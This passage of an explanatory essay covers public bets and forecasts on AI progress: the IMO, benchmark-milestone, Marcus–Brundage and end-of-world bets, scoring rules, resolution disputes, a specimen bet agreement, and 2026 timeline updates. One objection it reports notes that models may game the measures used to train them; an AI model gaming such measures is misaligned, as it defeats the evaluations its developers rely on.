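- The challenge also used formal, computer-readable problems and proofs, while the 2025 systems worked in ordinary language. According to a trader on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had said he would concede either way.
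- Christiano wanted the bet to turn on an AI "built before the IMO", but Yudkowsky had also spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its result after the closing ceremony, and traders on the market argued over how strictly to read the first wording.

Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve "yes", so Yudkowsky won, but the result did little to settle their original argument. Both systems solved the same five problems out of six. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged those five no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had said beforehand that he would change his mind less in that case. He had also warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous. By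 the time the bet resolved, one commenter had lost track of the views behind it.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in April 2022, in reply to a post that gave a better than 30 per cent chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at three to one in their own favour. Tomás B. took the first bet, at $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

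Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. In a retrospective, Barnett reviews each milestone and defends only the robot milestone.

| Milestone | What Barnett later thought |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
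| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Another three and a half years of the existing trend would be enough |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Above 80% on competition-level programming problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
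| A robot that washes and puts away dishes at nearly human speed | Still probably a sound choice |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and downloaded the problems only after making the bet. The earlier record of 6.9 per cent had made the test look hard, and it came from a version of GPT-2, by then an old and small model.

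Combining the milestones made the bet worse for Barnett and Besiroglu. If each milestone had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, two or more would happen 56 per cent of the time. The milestones were not independent, since one strong model could meet several, but Barnett and Besiroglu could still be likely to lose even if each milestone was unlikely.

Losing the bet changed Barnett's views, but he did not come to agree with the post it was answering. His median date for AI that transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that does very well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. Barnett had always seen a large gap between benchmarks and economic effects, and chose benchmarks because people on both sides expected high scores to come before AGI. He had also thought he was more likely to lose the 2030 bet than win it, and took it because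 the odds were good, so losing gave him little reason to change his mind.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to avoid the benchmark problem by using ordinary descriptions of work. Their bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

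Ordinary adults can do four of the ten tasks: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write brief biographies and obituaries without making up facts, and learn a new video game within hours. Two need professional skill: writing legal briefs without imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

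Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI has to manage at least one of the three prize-calibre tasks. The bet may then depend on whether a panel of judges approved by both men thinks a novel deserves a Pulitzer. The judges also have to decide whether AI could do a task that nobody has tried, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. They must also decide how much the systems may differ from task to task, since ten completely separate systems would not count.

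Two tasks have already needed amending. The obituaries now have to match those in the *New York Times* for length and quality. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original demand for "arbitrary" proofs, and the new version requires 20 successes out of 20 on papers that build on results already in computer-readable libraries. Some extra reading is allowed, but the page limit is listed only as "TBA".

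The bet is still open. At one point, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. In September 2026, sixteen months before the deadline, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count looks most open to doubt on the mathematics. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt has since conceded a different bet, on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

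Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they didn't say what fewer would mean. Marcus would win with seven, even if those were all the tasks on the list except the three prize-calibre ones.

### Turning "continual learning is solved" into a test

Patel's trigger from January 2026 has the opposite fault to most benchmarks. It describes something important, but nobody could score it. Patel's comparison with a colleague who has been in the job for six months, and not one in their first hour, suggests measuring how much a worker gains from experience:

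Learning ratio = (experienced AI − fresh AI) ÷ (experienced person − new person)

Each term is the share of tasks that the worker completes without needing correction. Suppose new programmers get 30 per cent right and programmers with six months on the team get 70 per cent, a gain of 40 points. If a fresh copy of a model gets 45 per cent right and a copy that has worked there for six months gets 55 per cent, the gain is 10 points and the ratio is 0.25. The model starts ahead of the new programmers but improves a quarter as much over the six months.

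A commitment could read:

> Continual learning counts as solved if the learning ratio is at least 0.8 in a trial completed by 31 December 2028. Twenty software teams each take on a copy of the same model and a newly hired programmer for six months. In the seventh month, each team sets 25 new tasks and gives them all to the experienced copy, a fresh copy, the experienced programmer and a new recruit. Both copies have the team's documentation and the same computing budget, and engineers may not retrain either copy by hand. Reviewers who do not know who did the work decide whether it needs correction. The trial is void if the fresh copy gets more than half the tasks right, or if the experienced copy has become worse at a standard set of unrelated tasks.

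The rule about the fresh copy guards against saturation. If a fresh copy already got 90 per cent right, six months could add at most 10 points, and with the same human gain of 40 points the ratio could not exceed 0.25. The most capable model would then fail because it had too little left to learn. The teams would therefore have to set tasks that depend on knowledge of their own code and customers.

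Even with 500 tasks for each kind of worker, each gain would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points, and a measured ratio of 0.8 would be uncertain by about 0.2. The true uncertainty is larger because tasks from the same team resemble one another. The trial also takes more than six months, and the lab will probably have released a better model by then.

A model that keeps excellent notes would pass the test even if it learned nothing in the usual technical sense. Many researchers would say this doesn't solve continual learning, because the model itself never changes. Excluding such a model would require access to its internals and a definition of learning that both sides accept. Patel's comparison is about what the model is like to work with, which is a reason to let the notes count.

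The larger loss is in scope, because Patel was describing an ability that would carry over to almost any job. A trial with twenty software teams can show only that a model learns on the job in software, where mistakes are easy to find and most of the knowledge is already written down. A nurse or a salesperson learns much more from things that nobody records. If the model passed, Patel could reasonably shift position less than the original trigger implied, and would need to write down how much less before the trial began.

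## Setting the odds, the deadline and the judge

Suppose an optimist gives lab revenue a 60 per cent chance of passing a threshold next year, and a sceptic gives it 20 per cent. They can bet at any price between those two figures. At a price of 40 per cent, the optimist risks $40 to win $60 and expects to gain 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20. The sceptic risks $60 to win $40 and expects to gain 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60 = $20. At 50 per cent, both would still accept, but the optimist would expect to gain only $10 and the sceptic $30.

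In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people made a bet of this kind on American economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. MacAskill's side wins if real output per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a year at some point before the end of 2033. It staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it would break even on average if the chance of winning were 20 per cent. If everyone bet to make money, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower. But MacAskill might think it is 25 per cent or 70 per cent, so bettors should record their own probabilities as well as the odds.

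Some venues fix the odds. Long Bets, a website for public bets that run for at least two years, accepts only even odds, according to the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*. Two people who gave an event probabilities of 30 and 5 per cent could not bet against each other there, because neither would take the "yes" side at even odds. They could lower the threshold that defines the event until one of them thought it more likely than not and the other still doubted it.

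### Scores for people who won't bet

A forecaster who doesn't want to risk money can state a probability and be scored on its accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If revenue passes the threshold, the optimist's 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the sceptic's 20 per cent scores 0.64. If it doesn't, the optimist scores 0.36 and the sceptic 0.04.

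Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. If p is what a forecaster believes and r is what they report, the score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second term is zero only when the report matches the belief. Someone who believes 60 per cent and reports it expects a score of 0.24. Reporting 90 per cent raises that to 0.33. Without the squaring, the same person would expect 0.48 for an honest answer and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Exaggerating can also help in a contest that rewards only first place, because an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming top.

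The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 0.1 per cent, and it happens, they score 0.98 and 0.998, although the result favours the first by ten to one. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them properly. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how Christiano and Yudkowsky set their stakes on the Mathematical Olympiad. However, anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

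A single threshold for a quantity such as revenue discards information, because a result just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. Forecasters can avoid this by giving probabilities for several thresholds and averaging the scores. The table shows two invented forecasts for the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027.

| Chance that revenue exceeds | $150 billion | $200 billion | $250 billion | $300 billion |
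|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 60% | 25% | 10% | 3% |

If revenue came to $210 billion, the optimist's average Brier score would be 0.09 and the sceptic's 0.18. At $350 billion, the scores would be 0.24 and 0.62, a much larger gap. With only the $200 billion threshold, the optimist would score 0.09 and the sceptic 0.56 in both cases.

Metaculus asks forecasters for a full range of this kind. On its question about the labs' combined run rate at the end of 2025, their estimate at one point was $29.8 billion, close to the result of about $30 billion. Unlike that single figure, a full range also shows how likely they thought $20 billion or $40 billion was.

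### The luck of the dates

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make resources scarce, and Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and both sides tracked $200 worth of each. If the basket's price rose faster than inflation, Simon would pay the difference; otherwise Ehrlich would. By 1990 the basket had lost more than half its real value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

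Many people took this as proof that Simon was right about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of these 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5 per cent. He would also have won 59 per cent of the 83 periods of 25 years. The decade from 1980 was one of the 15 worst for him.

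Those 98 periods overlap, so they provide less evidence than 98 separate periods would. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the one from 1951 to 1961, and fewer than eleven separate decades fit into the data. The choice of periods also affects who wins. An earlier count, which Kiel and colleagues cite, used separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of the ten bets, as well as a single bet on the whole century.

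Simon's win in his bet with Ehrlich was weak evidence about scarcity. If Ehrlich's theory implied that prices would fall in 30 per cent of decades and Simon's implied 60 per cent, a fall favoured Simon's theory by only two to one. Metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels and wars.

The payment in Simon's wager depended on how far metal prices moved. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, treat the wager as a short sale, a trade that profits when prices fall. Simon could win at most $1,000, if the metals became worthless, but his possible losses had no limit. Bettors on lab revenue who want the payment to scale with the result should therefore agree on a maximum.

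Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a rematch. According to *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered a long list of new bets in 1995, but Simon refused them all, saying they weren't really about human well-being. Simon and Ehrlich would have had a better test if they had agreed in 1980 to repeat the bet on several later dates.

A bettor with $300 could put $100 on AI lab revenue in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, with a higher threshold each year. A shortage of computing power in one year would then cost only a third of the stake. The results would still be related, since a lab that has a poor 2027 starts 2028 from a lower base. But they would be less closely related than rolling twelve-month totals, because successive totals share most of their quarters.

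Bettors also need to decide whether the event has to happen in a given period or at any time up to a deadline. MacAskill and Moll chose the second, so a single boom before the end of 2033 would be enough. A 20 per cent chance over more than seven years is about 3 per cent a year. To exclude recoveries from recessions, they measure growth from the highest level output had reached at least a year earlier. If the economy shrank by 15 per cent and then fully recovered within a year, ordinary figures would show growth of almost 18 per cent, but this measure would show none.

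### When money may be worthless or plentiful

Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect the winnings if they're right. *Betting on bad futures* explains that in 2012 the economist Garett Jones proposed paying that person first and having them pay back a larger sum if the world survives.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of the best-known example. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the danger of AI ending the world is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface on that date.

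Money doubles in 13 years at an interest rate of 5.5 per cent, since 1.055¹³ is about 2. Caplan therefore considers this mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. For Yudkowsky it is a loan that he won't have to repay if the world ends. If r is the real interest rate he would pay on another loan and p is the chance of catastrophe, he breaks even when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

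If he could borrow elsewhere at 2 per cent, he should accept only if he thought a catastrophe was at least 35 per cent likely. At 4 per cent the figure would be 17 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent he should accept even if he expected no catastrophe. Many personal loans have higher rates than that, so an observer can learn very little from his acceptance about how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

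Prepayment also depends on trust, because if Yudkowsky spends the $100, Caplan has to rely on him to find the $200 in 2030. Yudkowsky could set the $100 aside to be sure of repaying, but then he would get no use out of being paid early.

The bets still have some value as public signals. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn later accepted $250 from him against $500 on the same terms. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet with someone else, and in the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he argued that a smaller sum would have had less impact.

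Someone who expects fast AI progress may have better uses for the money than a bet. If AI is about to transform the economy, shares in chip makers and labs might rise enormously in the same scenario where the bet pays. If MacAskill wins, his $10,000 becomes $50,000, including his stake. Shares that rose more than fivefold would return more, and would probably keep some of their value if the growth never came. Someone worried about catastrophe might prefer to spend the $10,000 on preventing it.

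This objection is strongest when both sides have to hand over their stakes at the start. The growth bet doesn't require that, so MacAskill can keep his $10,000 invested or spend it in the meantime, provided he can pay if he loses. The drawback is that the winner has to trust the loser to pay.

Money is also worth less to a winner who is already rich. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. Suppose the optimist with a 60 per cent forecast expects everyone to be ten times richer if the event happens. The $60 prize is then worth $6 in today's terms, and the bet at 40 per cent has an expected value of 0.6 × $6 − 0.4 × $40 = −$12.40. This optimist should refuse any price above about 13 per cent, and a sceptic might wrongly take that refusal as a sign that the optimist doesn't believe the forecast.

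The best remedy is to bet on an event that would happen before the value of money changes. A year of 15 per cent growth would make the average American only 15 per cent richer, so Moll's $40,000 would still be worth winning. The money would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need it more than ever then.

### Who decides, and from what

Bettors need to say whether only the event must happen before the deadline, or whether the news of it must come out by then too. In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket disputed this in a bet on whether Strategy, a large holder of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, and the price of "yes" jumped from 10 per cent to about 80. Polymarket then posted a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the price fell below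 1 per cent.

Disputed Polymarket questions go to a vote by holders of the digital token UMA. In a market about a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, they upheld "no" with 98.6 per cent of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader claimed to have lost $500,000.

Galaxy (2026), an investment firm that held "yes" shares, called the note a retroactive change of rules. Its argument is convincing despite that stake, because the original rules required only that Strategy sell bitcoin by the deadline. Galaxy recommends that every question specify in advance whether the date of the event or the date of its confirmation counts. It also wants to bar voters who have money on the result, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation that found at least one such voter in roughly one in five disputes.

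A bet on lab revenue can easily go wrong in the same way, because companies publish revenue after the period it covers. Manifold's *Anthropic highest annualized revenue run rate by end of September 2026* had rules meant to handle this. If Anthropic was a listed company on 30 September, resolution would wait up to 45 days for its quarterly results. If it was still private, which it was, only figures published by 30 September would count. A straight line between July's run rate and Sacra's estimate for October suggests about $75 billion at the end of September. Without a credible report in time, the $70 billion threshold could therefore resolve "no" even though Anthropic had passed it.

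In another market, Manifold's *OpenAI reaches $100B revenue in 2028?*, traders began betting before the organiser had decided whether the question meant the year's total or the run rate. The organiser wanted the result to show whether AI was a bubble, and suggested that if OpenAI seemed to be buying its sales with investors' money, another market could decide whether those doubts were credible. Traders were therefore forecasting both OpenAI's revenue and how these questions would be settled.

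MacAskill and Moll's agreement handles revised data well. It names one official series, and if the first figure shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors wait for the statistics agency's third estimate. Revisions after settlement don't affect the result. The agreement also guards against a changed definition by counting only humans in output per person, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. But if the agency drops the series, a neutral arbiter decides. The bettors have yet to choose the arbiter, and by the time they need one, each side may know which candidates would favour it.

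Trust can replace some of these rules. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet between Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. The result depends on what seems plausible "according to Bryan Caplan". Karnofsky presumably values Caplan's reputation for honest betting more than a neutral judge, but few other bettors could rely on such a reputation.

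On Long Bets, the bettors decide who won if both are alive and agree. Otherwise, the Long Now Foundation decides. Each bettor puts at least $200 into an investment fund at the start. The foundation keeps half of the investment growth, and the winner's chosen charity gets the stakes and the other half. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* calculates that these terms make a bet longer than six years a poor deal for someone 60 per cent sure of winning. Friends can instead agree by email or put the money in a joint investment account, as *Long Term Bets* suggests.

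The website's first bet, from 2002, leaves much more to its judges. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people chatting with it by text could not reliably tell it from a human. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

- Kurzweil and Kapor each take or fill one seat on a committee of three, and those two members choose the third. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views.
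- The committee picks three judges, who each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece.
- The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the people.
- The bettors can change the rules only if these prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

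The two-hour rule has already mattered. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave participants five minutes to chat with GPT-4.5 and a human at once, and participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The studies may also have used models of different strength, but a bet that specified only "the Turing test" would have let both Kurzweil and Kapor claim victory.

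Kurzweil and Kapor wrote careful rules, but they did not specify how many of the three or more trials in each session the computer must pass. If it had a 50 per cent chance in each of three independent trials, it would have an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one and a 13 per cent chance of passing all three. In October 2025, forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance on a Metaculus question written by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. They were partly forecasting how many passes the committee would require.

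### People who work at the labs

Finance staff, managers and some investors learn a lab's revenue before the public does. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports rampant insider trading on military events, and people could trade on advance knowledge of revenue in the same way. Insiders may also influence the result. An executive can choose to announce a run rate a week before or after a deadline, but can't easily add $20 billion to a year's audited sales.

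American securities law can make it a crime to trade shares on a company's important unpublished information, or to pass that information to someone who trades. Commodities law has similar rules that can cover prediction markets. A contract on a single company's revenue might also count as a kind of swap that ordinary investors may trade only on a securities exchange. These rules affect a growing number of people, since Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) describes an expanding supply of contracts that refer to listed companies.

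Lab employees should therefore talk to a lawyer before they bet on revenue. Even a confident public forecast could reveal confidential information. They could instead name a result that doesn't appear in the accounts, as Clark did in January 2026. But they may also learn of research results early, so outsiders who bet against them should ask what they know.

### A specimen agreement

The agreement below is between two invented people and uses the labs' recognised revenue, treating partner sales as each lab does. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably book about $89 billion together for 2026. Doubling that in 2027 would bring it to $178 billion, and tripling it to $267 billion, so the threshold is set roughly midway, at $220 billion. Both outcomes are plausible. You and Bye report that OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, but also that technology companies with sales above $1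 billion very rarely double them in a year.

> 1. Helen Marsh and David Osei make this bet on 14 December 2026. Marsh gives the event in clause 2 a 60 per cent chance, and Osei gives it 20 per cent.
> 2. The event is that OpenAI and Anthropic together recognise more than $220 billion of revenue for calendar year 2027.
> 3. If the event happens, Osei will give $600 to the Against Malaria Foundation. If it does not, Marsh will give $400 to Doctors Without Borders. The loser will pay within 30 days of the judge's decision. Nobody will hold the stakes before then.
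> 4. For each company, the judge will use its audited accounts for 2027. If the company has not published them by 30 June 2028, the judge will use the full-year recognised revenue in its latest regulatory filing or official statement. If there is none, the judge will use the median of the full-year figures that Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times have reported. Run rates and forecasts do not count.
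> 5. If a company corrects a figure before the judge's decision, the judge will use the corrected figure. Later corrections will not reopen the bet.
> 6. Anthropic now reports partner sales gross and OpenAI reports them net. If either changes its method, the judge will use the effect it discloses to convert its figure back to the current method.
> 7. If either company buys another business after today, the judge will subtract that business's revenue where the accounts disclose it. If another company buys OpenAI or Anthropic, the judge will use the revenue that the buyer reports for it.
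> 8. The judge is Joan Petrie, an accountant, or Samuel Boyle if Petrie cannot act. Neither has a stake in this bet or owns shares in either company. The judge will publish a decision with reasons within 14 days of obtaining both figures, and that decision is final.
> 9. Neither party works for or advises either company, owns its shares or has confidential information about it. A party whose position changes will tell the other at once, and the terms will stay the same.
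> 10. The bet is void, and nobody pays, if a party dies before the decision, if neither judge can act, or if the judge has no figure for one of the companies by 31 December 2028. It is also void if a company changes its treatment of partner sales without disclosing the effect and the total is between $176 billion and $264 billion.
> 11. Marsh now sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do most remote jobs by the end of 2035, and Osei sees a 10 per cent chance. If the event in clause 2 happens, Marsh will move to 58 per cent and Osei to 20. If it does not, Marsh will move to 38 per cent and Osei to 7.5. If the bet is void, neither has to move.

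## What people did when their indicators came in

Unlike the invented Marsh and Osei, few real forecasters write down how much a result will change their views. But several did name results in advance, and most of those results had come in by late 2026.

### Patel's change of view

Neither result that Dwarkesh Patel named in January 2026 occurred. Lab revenue stayed well within the $40 billion to $200 billion band. Continual learning seems to have remained unsolved, since Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

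Patel's forecast changed anyway. On 13 November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. This milestone is harder to reach than AGI as most people use the term, and both dates are earlier than any in Patel's January range of 5 to 15 years.

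The first of Patel's two main reasons was evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The OpenAI figure is the weakest evidence because it measures how much AI the researchers used, not what they achieved with it.

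The other reason was progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In October 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it leads to, whereas a lab wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain why. AI is good at searching persistently and combining known ideas, and these skills should therefore be more useful to a lab than to a mathematics department.

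Two readers raised further objections. One used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this progress there. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, but argued that an AI good only at AI research could fix the other weaknesses and compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. The other, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cited a study, done with a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise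 in other fields.

Wu's objection is the harder one to answer, especially since models have so far failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful. The study of training data also covers only the first stage of training, but Wu asked about the tasks and scoring rules that labs build afterwards.

The revenue band was too wide to be a good indicator for Patel's purpose. Even if three labs had each earned what *AI 2027* forecast for the leading one, their total would have stayed within the band, so a result in that range would be little evidence against even very fast progress.

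Changing the forecast was still reasonable, because the new evidence answered two questions that Patel had already asked in public, either of which would have been a better trigger than revenue. In the January discussion with Burry and colleagues, Patel said "the million-dollar question" was how much AI was really speeding up the labs' researchers, and guessed that the answer was closer to METR's early finding of a slowdown. Two years before the November essay, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models with so much knowledge don't connect ideas and make discoveries.

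But nobody can check whether the change was the right size, because Patel had not specified a size in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that many of November's changes of mind were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and forecasters should have known roughly what METR would find. Mowshowitz also moved towards shorter timelines, but put the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent.

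### Burry and Clark

Burry remained a critic. In October 2026 he again attacked the industry's economics and hoped for a crash that would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). Later that month he reportedly called the AI boom "catastrophically vulnerable" based on Anthropic's filing (Mark, 2026, *Wow, Morgan Stanley is actually telling the truth! We must be close*).

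Those remarks are consistent with his revenue trigger, since application revenue stayed far below $500 billion. But revenue was rising fast, and because his only threshold was five times the starting level, he had not committed to changing his view after any smaller increase. An earlier threshold at $200 billion, tied to a smaller change of view, would have put some pressure on him to make that change within the year.

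Jack Clark's trigger about scaling did not occur. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, despite repeated predictions of a wall. In January, Clark's main worry was that AI might come to build AI without people, and Clark hoped that Anthropic would publish research during 2026 on how much its tools actually helped its developers. The November evidence is more relevant to these remarks than to the scaling trigger. Patel and Clark had both called the speed-up inside the labs a crucial unknown, but neither named it when McKenzie asked what would change their minds.

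### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared each numerical prediction for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027* with what had happened. It found that, overall, events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category and then across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84. At 65 per cent, the scenario's take-off from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the original, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 per cent, it would run from about May 2027 to June 2028. The team chose the less flattering figure and explained why, but it is safest to set the averaging rule in the original plan, before anyone knows what result each method gives.

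OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, with a run rate of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. A year later, revenue was again ahead of the scenario and valuation behind it. *AI 2027* had the leading company at $55 billion of annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion by the end of October, and the company was worth roughly $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

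Two of the grades depended on which figures were compared. The length of coding tasks that AI could finish was growing at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the team's published graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of its model. The two percentages differ because the graph contained an error. A reader in April 2025 could see only the graph, so 66 per cent is the grade for the forecast as published. The 104 per cent figure is useful for judging the model behind it.

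The other dispute was about uplift, or how much AI speeds up the labs' own software research. The team estimated that uplift had moved at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. A critic argued that this mattered more than the overall figure of 65 per cent, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the uplift figure was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, when the scenario begins.

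Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.60, and the team now thinks it rose from 1.10 to 1.35. Measured from the old starting point, uplift gained 0.05, or 17 per cent of the predicted 0.30. Measured from the new one, it gained 0.25, or 83 per cent. The critic is right that uplift is lower than predicted, but the team is right that it has not been growing at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. A delay in months is a fairer measure than either percentage. If the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it takes about four months to grow from 0.35 to the predicted 0.60.

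By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then published its findings on Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the doubling in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the measure that had lagged furthest in February five months ahead of the scenario.

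Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4 per cent. The whole team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning an AI that a lab would give up its human researchers to keep, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland's forecast changed especially sharply. In August, Lifland's median date for automating coding alone, normally an earlier milestone, was January 2030.

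Lifland and colleagues published the 4 per cent figure and looked for the fault in their model, which is the right way to handle a failed forecast. Their new dates may still rely too heavily on one report. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the share due to AI was a further guess.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on 2027

On 27 November Patel published a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. They disagreed less than Patel had expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises Kokotajlo as giving a chance of over 50 per cent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil as giving about 20 per cent. Erdil himself said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

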